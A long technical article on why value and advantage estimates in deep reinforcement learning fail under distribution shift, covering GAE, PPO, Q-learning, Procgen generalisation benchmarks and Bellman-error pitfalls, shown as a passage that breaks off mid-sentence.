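# Generalisation under distribution shift in deep reinforcement learning: why value and advantage estimates fail off the training distribution

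## What do value and advantage estimates do, and what counts as a distribution shift?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and researchers have used it to play video games, steer robots and tune language models. Most of its algorithms estimate how much reward is still to come. The agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if the outcome is better than the estimate, and less likely if it is worse. Training fits the estimate to the situations the agent meets, so in other situations the estimate may be badly wrong and the agent may act worse as a result. How much worse depends on what has changed between training and use.

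Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play seven Atari games from only the screen pixels and the score, using the same network design and training procedure for each game. The system beat earlier methods on six games and an expert human player on three. But each game needed its own training run, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

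### States, values and advantages

The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a numerical reward $r_t$ and lands in a new state. The dynamics of the environment give the probability of each new state, and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards,

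$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return.

Two value functions describe what a policy can expect. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. Their difference is the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state:

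$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Suppose an agent stands at a fork and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right gives no reward but leads to a second room, where one more step gives a reward of either 4 or 0, with equal odds, and ends the episode. The second room therefore has a value of 2. At the fork, $Q$ is 1 for left and $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ for right. A policy that goes each way half the time has $V = 1.4$, so the advantage is −0.4 for left and +0.4 for right. If the policy improves until it goes right nine times in ten, $V$ rises to 1.72 and the advantage of going right shrinks to 0.08, although the environment has not changed. The correct value and advantage at a state therefore depend on the policy as well as the environment.

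Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's weights $\theta$ along the average of $\hat A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\hat A_t$ is an estimate of the advantage. A positive estimate raises the probability of the action and a negative one lowers it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that weighting by the true advantage, rather than by the whole return, gives almost the lowest variance possible. The true advantage is unknown, so it has to be estimated.

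### Observed returns and bootstrapping

One way to estimate the advantage is to play the episode out, add up the rewards and subtract the baseline. At the fork, an agent that goes right gets a return of 3.6 or 0. With a baseline of 1.4, the advantage estimate is +2.2 or −1.4. Neither is close to the true advantage of +0.4. The estimate is unbiased, because it averages +0.4 over many episodes, but it has high variance.

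Bootstrapping avoids the wait. The agent observes one reward and lets its existing value estimate stand in for everything after that, so the training target for $V(s_t)$ becomes $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. The gap between this target and the current estimate is the one-step error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the agent correctly values the second room at 2, then $\delta_t$ is +0.4 every time it goes right. If it has rarely entered that room and values it at 1 instead, $\delta_t$ is −0.5 every time. Averaging over more visits to the fork won't remove this error, and training will push the policy away from the better path until the estimate for the second room improves.

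Generalised advantage estimation, or GAE, is a dial between the two. Schulman and colleagues define it as a weighted average of estimates that use one observed reward, two, three and so on before handing over to the value function, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. The sum simplifies to

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}.$$

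At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step error remains, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which has low variance but is biased by any error in $V(s_{t+1})$. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate values cancel and the estimate becomes the observed return minus $V(s_t)$. Its average is correct for the chosen discount however inaccurate $V$ is, but its variance is high. For the agent that undervalues the second room, the average GAE estimate for going right is $-0.5 + 0.9\lambda$, so the update is in the correct direction only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.56.

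*T1* (2026) uses the high setting, with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, to train a language-model agent for long tasks in a computer terminal. The training still uses a separate value network as large as the agent, at 122 billion parameters. With these settings the value network supplies only the baseline, and errors in the baseline add noise to the advantage estimate without shifting its average.

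### Q-learning and PPO

Q-learning estimates the action values of the best possible policy. Its training target is $r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$. It has no separate policy network, so the agent picks the action with the highest $Q$, apart from some random moves during training. Mnih and colleagues, who applied Q-learning to Atari games with their deep Q-network, stress that the target depends on the network's own weights, whereas in supervised learning the targets are fixed before learning begins. The maximum also tends to select values that are too high by chance.

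Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, uses two estimators: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates $V$. The actor gathers a batch of experience, the critic's values turn it into advantage estimates, and the algorithm then makes several passes over the batch. Because the policy changes between passes while the data do not, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limit how much an update can gain by moving away from the policy that gathered the batch. With $\rho_t$ for the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

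$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big).$$

With the typical $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action has become 20% more likely. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other penalty on policy change. When the actor and critic share a network, the loss adds the critic's squared error to the policy objective, so learning values also shapes the features that the policy uses.

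### When the policy departs from the data

PPO's clipping guards against a mild distribution shift. The environment is the same, but the policy now differs from the one that gathered the data, so it takes different actions and reaches different states. This problem is most severe in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot interact further with the environment. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* when the shift in actions and the shift in states each cause problems.

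Actions missing from the dataset cause errors during offline training. To compute a target for a recorded step, the algorithm needs the value of the action the new policy would take next, but the dataset may contain no example of that action in that state. Training also pushes the policy toward actions with high estimated values, so it increasingly favours actions whose values are overestimated. An online agent would try such an action, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot, so the error passes into the next round of targets.

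Standard offline algorithms evaluate the policy and $Q$ only at states in the dataset, so unfamiliar states cause no harm during training. They cause harm at test time, when the policy's own actions lead it outside the dataset. Levine and colleagues illustrate how large the harm can be with a result about imitation, in which a policy learns from perfect action labels and errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the states in its data. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best available bound on its expected mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can lead to states where its error rate can exceed $\epsilon$. If the policy trains on the states it visits itself, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake, ignoring a constant. This example has no value function, so poor performance in unfamiliar states is not by itself evidence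 that a critic went wrong.

### When the environment is new

An agent may also meet a game map, a robot or a patient that was absent from training. The standard tool for describing this is the contextual Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, defined as a set of contexts $\mathcal C$, a set of states and a set of actions that all contexts share, and a function that assigns to each context $c$ its own decision process:

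$$\mathcal M(c) = \big(\mathcal S, \mathcal A, p^c, r^c, \pi_0^c\big).$$

The dynamics $p^c$, the rewards $r^c$ and the distribution of starting states $\pi_0^c$ may vary with the context, which stays fixed for an episode. The guiding example was a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. These affect how a visitor responds and don't change during a visit. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the context can also change what the agent observes, so it covers changes of colour or camera angle that don't change the underlying task. Zero-shot generalisation is then performance in contexts outside the training set, with no further weight updates.

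How the test contexts relate to the training contexts makes a large difference. In Procgen, a benchmark of generated video games, the context is the random seed that determines a level, and the training and test seeds come from the same pool, with the training seeds sampled at random. A new level differs in detail but comes from the same generator as the training levels. When a robot moves from simulation to a real workshop, however, there may be no simulator setting that matches the real friction or camera. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee et al., 2026) tests the two cases separately, training on 20 contexts and then evaluating on 20 new ones for interpolation and 20 more for extrapolation. Success on held-out levels from one generator is evidence about interpolation and doesn't show that a robot trained in simulation will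 perform well in a real workshop.

The difficulty of a shift depends on what changes, as well as on distance from the training range. Benad and colleagues give the example of a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the opposite way. Similarly, if a robot's motors may be wired in either direction, the two wirings need opposite commands, and a compromise works for neither. Changes in mass or gravity are often easier to handle, because one policy can do well across a range of them.

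*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy case. The context is 0 or 1, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. An agent that cannot observe the context cannot tell which action is best. If both contexts are equally likely, the value of each action is 0.5 and every advantage is zero. These estimates are correct as averages over contexts, but they don't help the agent choose an action in either context. A better critic would not help, because the agent needs the context itself or a way to infer it from what has happened so far in the episode. This is why Kirk and colleagues allow the policy to depend on the episode's history.

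### Drift during training

Even an agent that stays in one environment learns from data and targets that keep changing. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identify three causes. As the policy improves, the agent reaches states it never visited under a random policy. The true values change with the policy, as they did at the fork. Bootstrapped targets change even under a fixed policy, because they contain an estimate that is still changing.

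Such drift can harm generalisation even after it stops. Igl and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, an image classification dataset, where they could control the drift. They altered the training data for the first 1,000 of 2,500 passes. One run began with a small subset of the data that grew, another with wrong labels that were gradually corrected, and a third with some labels redrawn at random on each pass, fewer of them over time. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct data. Final accuracy on the training images was almost the same as it would have been without the alterations, but accuracy on test images was clearly lower and did not recover.

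Image classification is only a stand-in for reinforcement learning, but the same group found a matching pattern in agents. They periodically trained a fresh network to imitate the current agent, then replaced the agent with it. In Climber, one of the Procgen games, this raised the score on test levels but not on training levels. We would expect this if early drift leaves poor features behind, although the procedure changes more than the amount of drift. On this account, the damage happens during training but shows only on new levels.

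### Where a wrong estimate does its damage

A Q-learning agent has no separate policy, so it chooses actions at test time using its value estimates. If a new level causes the network to rate a bad action highest, the agent takes that action.

In actor-critic methods, value errors affect behaviour less directly, because the critic is usually used only in training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) observes that after PPO most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy, and often do not save the value model. Some critics could not run in deployment at all. *EVOL* (2026) trains a recommender of learning paths for students, and its critic takes as input a simulated student's changing mastery of the material, which a real tutoring system cannot observe. Once a critic is discarded, the errors it would have made on a new level cannot affect the agent's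 behaviour. Its errors matter only through the policy that its advantages helped to train and, if the two shared a network, through the features they shared.

Some systems, however, still use the critic when they act. Liu and colleagues use it to search over possible continuations as a language model writes. In tests of generating text with a given sentiment, this raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive text and 26 for negative, compared with sampling from the same policy alone. The robot system in *DexWAC* (2026) samples eight candidate movements and carries out the one with the highest $Q$. In systems like these, a critic's errors in unfamiliar scenes again lead to errors in behaviour.

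However, discarding the critic does not make its earlier errors harmless. *Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2008) argues that, in the limiting case, an ideal actor trained to convergence against a fixed critic chooses whatever action the critic rates highest, just as a Q-learning agent would. A recent experiment with a language model came close to this. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), an actor trained against a frozen critic improved at first. Then the critic's average score for the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80 on a log-odds scale, while the true success rate of the same batch fell from 78% to 0%. Giving the critic more data before freezing it did not prevent the collapse, but refitting it after every actor step on the actor's current outputs did.

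## How much performance is lost in new environments, and how is the loss measured?

For years, most researchers tested an agent on the same game it had trained on. A high score in such a test can come from skill or memorisation. To tell which, researchers need to test the agent in situations it hasn't seen, compare its new score with a reference point, and check its value estimates separately.

### From one game board to thousands of levels

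Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent in situations only slightly off its usual path. They rebuilt Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies, so they could edit the board. They trained a deep Q-network on the normal game, then started it on a board with one segment already filled in. This put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell to about a tenth. When they filled in up to four segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent often stood still until the episode ended. The altered boards were not much harder in themselves, since networks trained with filled segments or moved starting positions earned 77% and 90%, respectively, of what the original network earned on the normal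 game.

Hand-edited boards allow only a few such tests. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a numerical seed. The player starts at the far left and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. The group trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on training sets of different sizes, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a simple three-layer network and by a deeper residual network.

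| Training levels | Simple network: training | Simple network: new | Residual network: training | Residual network: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost every level they had trained on and about two thirds of the new ones. At 4,000 levels, the gap between these two success rates was about 2 points for the residual network and still 12 for the simple one. The gap also depends on the game. In a maze game from the same study, the residual network, with memory added, still had a gap of 12 points at 16,000 levels, which fell to 1 point only at 64,000.

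Procgen extended the idea to 16 games, all with the same 15 actions and a small colour image as input. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) recommended training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, which needs about an eighth of the computing power. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the easy version, training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on the levels after them.

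In almost every Procgen game, agents overfitted to small training sets, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. The benchmark uses 500 training levels because generalisation begins to appear at around that number. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on the benchmark's design. It is useful for comparing methods, but not for predicting how much performance an agent will lose in another setting.

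They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, which is roughly how Atari training works. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their scores when the levels came in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### What the generalisation gap leaves out

The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on held-out levels. It can be small because an agent plays badly on both, as Cobbe and colleagues noted for some Procgen games. It can also hide real progress. In a harder variant of CoinRun, raising the number of training levels from 6,400 to 409,600 lifted the test score from 11.4 to 15.2, even though the gap at 6,400 levels was only 0.3. Training scores also rose, probably because easier levels helped the agents learn the harder ones.

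Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, proposes comparing every generalisation gap with a random floor, the return of an agent that picks actions uniformly at random on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy-mode levels of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, with six runs per game using three random seeds for each of two network designs.

There are two ways to test a PPO policy. The agent can sample from its action probabilities, as it does in training, or it can always take the most probable action. Keshari tested the same trained networks both ways on 100 held-out levels:

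| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, networks scored about five times the floor when their actions were sampled from the policy, but the same networks scored below the floor in all six runs when they always took the most probable action. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling in all six runs, so no single correction converts one kind of score into the other.

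A plausible explanation for the Miner result is that a deterministic agent can repeat the same failing moves forever, while one that samples its moves eventually escapes. Keshari also considered whether duplicate actions were responsible. Several of Procgen's 15 actions have the same effect in Miner, so the probability of the agent's preferred move may be split among them, leaving a worse move with the highest single probability. But adding up the probabilities of duplicate actions before choosing did not raise the score, which counts against this explanation.

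Heist shows how a gap can mislead even with sampled actions. The player must find keys and open locks to reach a gem, and a level pays either 10 or nothing. After 8 million steps the trained policy solved about 29% of held-out levels and random play about 32%, a difference well within the noise. Runs of 25 million steps raised the return on training levels from 4.42 to 6.94, against a training floor of 3.54, but the held-out return only went from 2.88 to 3.00. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94. Someone who saw only the gap might conclude that longer training had made the agent worse at new levels, when it had never been measurably better than chance on them. (The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so training length may not be the only cause.)

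Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven tested on held-out levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents, so the collapse seen in Miner probably doesn't affect their figures. However, nine didn't explicitly choose a rule for selecting actions in their evaluation code, and six reported running averages over a policy that was still changing.

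The older gaps are still valid differences between two returns, but without a chance-level score for comparison they can be weak evidence about generalisation. In the longer Heist runs, for example, one network design's gap was clearly larger than the other's, by 1.06 points, although both designs scored close to chance on held-out levels.

The study's agents were weak. After only 8 million training steps, they averaged 0.19 on held-out levels on Procgen's normalised scale, where 1 is roughly the best achievable score. This small training budget may not explain the Heist result, though, because Keshari reads the original Procgen curve for held-out Heist levels as ending near 2, which is also close to chance. With six runs per game, the results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive. Random play is also a weak baseline. Procgen's zero point is the score of an agent trained without seeing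 the screen, which is 5 in CoinRun. The sampled policy's 5.72 is well above random play but only slightly above that score.

### Tests beyond the training range

Procgen's held-out levels test only interpolation, but several recent benchmarks test extrapolation separately. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies the physics of simulated tasks. In one task, catching a ball in a cup, every method scored between 0.92 and 0.95 when the test settings were inside the training range, so the interpolation test showed hardly any difference between them. Outside that range, the paper's method had a probability of just over 0.6 of beating an agent trained on randomised physics, where 0.5 would mean no advantage.

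Many navigation benchmarks scatter goals over a map and reserve some for testing. These held-out goals can be easier than they look, because, as *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, an agent may reach them by interpolating between routes it learned in training. That paper instead places goals and obstacles near the centre of the map in training and near the edges in evaluation.

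Training on varied contexts may not be enough when the right action changes between them. The benchmark of Benad and colleagues includes such a case, in which motors may be wired in reverse. On held-out tasks, their method, which infers the context from recent experience, scored 58.1% higher on average than domain randomisation, which trains one policy over many contexts without any input identifying the current one. It scored only 11.5% higher than a standard agent that received the context as an extra input, so most of the advantage over domain randomisation seems to come from having information about the context at all.

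Agents can also lose performance when a game becomes easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games in ways that should not trouble a person, such as changing colours or stopping the traffic in a road-crossing game. In Pong, the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to watch the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The group removed this clue by making the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent.

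Across 17 games and about 30 variants, every type of agent scored lower on the variants than on the original games. The smallest overall drop was 20%, for an agent that receives a description of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. The comparison subtracts the score of random play on both versions, so that an easier game doesn't inflate the agent's result. In a study with 128 people, by contrast, players performed as well on many of the variants as on the originals. An agent can still score well after a large drop. IMPALA, one of the agents tested, averaged above human level on the altered games.

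### Checking values against fresh rollouts

None of these scores shows whether the value estimates were wrong. The direct way to find out is to start the agent in a chosen state of a new level, let it play to the end, and compare the discounted return with the estimate. Averaged over many such rollouts, the return approaches the true value $V^\pi(s)$, and the value error is

$$\Delta(s) = \hat V(s) - V^\pi(s).$$

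Rollouts used to check a critic's estimates must use the same policy, discount and reward scale as the returns it was trained to predict. A PPO critic estimates the value of a policy that samples its actions, so in a game like Miner, rollouts that always took the most probable action would make an accurate critic look far too optimistic.

Randomness in the returns is another trap. If $G$ is the return of a single rollout, the expected squared difference between estimate and return is

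$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat V(s)-G)^2\big] = \Delta(s)^2 + \text{Var}(G).$$

The second room in the earlier example gives a return of 4 or 0 with equal odds, so its true value is 2 and the variance of the return is 4. The average squared difference between estimate and return is 4 for a perfect critic and 5 for a critic that values the room at 1. Averaging 100 rollouts from the same state cuts the variance of the average return to 0.04, which makes the second critic's error easy to see. This usually requires a simulator that can return to an exact state. Without one, a researcher can still average the signed differences over many states to find out whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low overall.

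Witty and colleagues compared the network's value estimates with actual returns. On the normal Amidar game, the errors were small and fell about equally above and below zero. The network always overestimated on altered boards and in states it could have reached but normally didn't. The group produced those states by making the agent take random moves or by having it take over a game that a person or another agent had begun.

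Larger overestimates were correlated with lower rewards, but this doesn't establish that the overestimates caused the failures. The value error is the estimated value minus the actual return. If an agent freezes for some other reason, its return falls, so its value error rises even if its estimate stays the same.

### Why a low Bellman error is not enough

Fresh rollouts are expensive, and with a fixed dataset they may be impossible. A cheaper check uses recorded steps to test whether the estimates agree with each other. The Bellman error is the difference between an estimate and the average of its one-step target:

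$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb E\big[r + \gamma Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. If it is zero for every state and action, $Q$ is exactly right. But a small Bellman error does not imply a small value error, as Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* Writing $Q$ as the true value plus an error $\Delta$ makes the true values drop out, because they satisfy the equation exactly. What remains is

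$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\Delta(s',a')\big].$$

Errors of the same sign in neighbouring states largely cancel in the Bellman error. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the task never ends. If $Q$ is too high by 100 everywhere, the Bellman error is $100 - 99 = 1$. If $Q$ is instead wrong by 1 everywhere, with a random sign each time, the average size of the Bellman error is also 1, even though this $Q$ is a hundred times more accurate.

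The Bellman error can be small even when the value estimates are badly wrong. This is a serious weakness under distribution shift, because a critic may overvalue a whole new level, as the Amidar network overvalued its altered boards. Suppose a critic overvalues every state of a 500-step level by 1, with $\gamma$ at 0.999. The Bellman error is 0.001 at every step except the last, where it is 1 because no later estimate cancels the mistake. The average over the level is about 0.003.

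Missing data can also make the Bellman error misleading. Suppose one state leads to a second, all rewards are zero, and the dataset contains only the step between them. The true values are zero, but if $Q$ is 10 in the first state and $10/\gamma$ in the second, the Bellman error on the dataset is also zero. The mistake goes undetected because the dataset contains no step from the second state, and the same would be true with any other number in place of 10.

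Both problems appeared when Fujimoto and colleagues estimated the values of fixed expert policies for simulated robots. They compared three methods. One minimised the Bellman error directly, one fitted $Q$ to targets from a temporarily frozen copy of itself, and one fitted $Q$ to observed returns. On a single 1,000-step run of the HalfCheetah robot, with no relevant steps missing, the ranking by Bellman error was the reverse of the ranking by accuracy:

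| Training method | Average Bellman error | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise Bellman error | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Frozen-copy targets | 0.76 | 8.89 |
| Observed returns | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The group then collected larger datasets with increasingly noisy versions of the expert. On HalfCheetah, the first method's mean squared Bellman error fell from 0.96 on the expert's own data to 0.09 on the noisiest dataset, while its value error rose from 3% to 50% of the average true value. The frozen-copy method had a Bellman error of 144 on the noisiest dataset, but its value error was 25%.

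These experiments changed the data but not the environment, so they don't measure how large the mismatch between Bellman error and value error is on new levels. Bellman error still has some use, because it correlated strongly with value error when the group compared value functions from the same training method on the expert's own data.

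## How do bias and variance in an estimate turn into lost return?

An error in a value estimate lowers the return only if it changes what the agent does. A large error may have no effect if it raises the estimates for all actions equally. A small error can reduce the reward at every step if it reverses the ranking of two actions. The loss in return depends on how the errors differ between actions and how often the agent visits the states where they occur.

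### Bias, variance and squared error

For a given state and action, the expected squared error of an advantage estimate splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat A - A)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb E[\hat A] - A\big)^2 + \text{Var}(\hat A).$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. At the fork from the first section, where the true advantage of going right is +0.4, the estimate from observed returns has no bias and a variance of 3.24. The one-step estimate from the critic that undervalues the second room is always −0.5, so it has no variance and a squared bias of 0.81. The one-step estimate has a quarter of the squared error of the estimate from observed returns, but it has the wrong sign.

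Averaging four episodes lowers the return-based estimate's squared error to 0.81, the same as the one-step estimate's. Averaging more episodes lowers it further, while the one-step estimate's error stays at 0.81. Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than variance because a biased gradient can lead to a policy that is not even a local optimum, however much data is available.

### Which critic errors bias the policy gradient

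Let $e(s)$ be the critic's error, so that $\hat V(s) = V^\pi(s) + e(s)$. Substituting this into the one-step error gives

$$\delta_t = \big[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big] + \gamma e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t).$$

For a given state and action, the bracket averages to the true advantage. Writing $s'$ for the next state,

$$\mathbb E[\delta \mid s,a] = A^\pi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E[e(s') \mid s,a] - e(s).$$

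The last term, $-e(s)$, is the same whichever action the agent takes. The policy gradient multiplies it by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, and the average of that factor over the policy's own actions is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

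So an error in the value of the current state shifts the advantage estimates but not the average gradient. The middle term can bias the gradient because different actions lead to different next states. If every action led to states with the same average error, the middle term would cancel too.

If the policy chooses between left and right, $p$ is the probability of going right, and the policy's parameter is the log-odds of going right, then the average gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the amount by which the estimated advantage of right exceeds that of left. At the fork the true difference is 0.8. Undervaluing the second room by 1 lowers the estimate for right by 0.9 but doesn't change the estimate for left, because going left ends the episode. The estimated difference becomes −0.1, so the policy drifts toward the worse path.

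A uniform error can also affect the agent's choice when some actions end the episode and others don't. If the critic overvalues every state by 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the estimate for any action that leads to another state rises by 4.5. When all actions lead to another state, the differences between their estimates stay the same. At the fork, only going right leads to another state, so only that action gets the extra 4.5. Here the error happens to favour the better path, but it would favour going right by the same amount if the second room were empty.

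GAE adds up many one-step errors, so the critic's mistakes at later states enter as well. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, work out how much weight each mistake gets. The error at a state $l$ steps ahead appears twice in the sum: with weight $\gamma(\gamma\lambda)^{l-1}$ as the end of one step, and with weight $-(\gamma\lambda)^l$ as the start of the next. Adding the two gives, for a long episode,

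$$\mathbb E\big[\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} \mid s_t,a_t\big] - A^\pi(s_t,a_t) = -e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{\infty} \gamma^l\lambda^{l-1}\,\mathbb E\big[e(s_{t+l}) \mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the one-step result. At $\lambda = 1$ only $-e(s_t)$ remains, and it cancels from the average gradient. At the fork, the estimated difference between right and left is $-0.1 + 0.9\lambda$, so the average update favours going right, the better path, once $\lambda$ is above about 0.11. The estimate for going right is positive only when $\lambda$ is above 0.56, but between 0.11 and 0.56 the estimate for going left is even more negative.

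With the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, a value error at the next state has a weight of about 0.05 in the advantage estimate, compared with 0.99 at $\lambda = 0$. But the weights on the next state and all those after it still add up to 0.83. GAE therefore greatly reduces the effect of an error at a single state, but does little to reduce an error that extends over a whole unfamiliar region when one action leads into that region and another does not.

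The cancellation assumes that the current policy gathered the data and that the critic was fixed beforehand. PPO breaks the first assumption when it makes several passes over a batch. Su and colleagues also point out that the sign of the advantage estimate determines which side of PPO's clipping applies. A baseline error large enough to flip that sign can therefore distort a PPO update even at $\lambda = 1$.

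### How noise produces wrong updates

A critic error that cancels out of the average gradient still adds noise. Suppose the agent at the fork takes each path half the time and learns from full returns, but the critic overvalues the fork itself by 5. The average gradient is 0.2 with or without this error, while the variance of a single visit's contribution rises from 0.41 to 6.66. The agent therefore needs about 16 times as many visits to estimate the gradient as precisely. If it updates after 100 visits, the chance that the update favours the worse path rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5.

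Even a perfect baseline would leave some noise in the gradient. In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the gradient's variance into three parts, which come from the states the agent happens to visit, the actions it tries there, and everything that happens afterwards. The baseline affects only the part due to actions. On a simulated humanoid robot with full returns, the variance from later events was much larger than the action variance that remained with an ideal state baseline. GAE reduces the variance from later events, at the risk of bias.

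Accepting some bias can help. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, trained simulated robots with $\lambda$ at 0.95 and at 1. They compared PPO with the basic policy gradient method, which has no clipping and updates the policy once per batch. They updated the basic method's critic 100 times per batch.

| Method | $\lambda$ | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah |
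|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | 0.95 | 2,602 | 3,458 | 4,929 |
| Basic policy gradient | 1 | 2,323 | 3,124 | 4,381 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 1,965 | 2,528 | 4,489 |
| PPO | 1 | 1,611 | 1,431 | 2,604 |

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the bias from bootstrapping, but the average return fell in every case, probably because variance increased. It fell by about 10% for the basic method and by over 40% for PPO on two of the robots. The individual differences are uncertain because PPO's score on HalfCheetah at $\lambda = 0.95$ had a standard deviation of about 2,700. A different batch size could also change the balance between bias and variance.

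### The performance difference lemma

To find out what a changed policy gains or loses, we need to connect advantages to returns. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a result now known as the performance difference lemma. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy from the start of an episode. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

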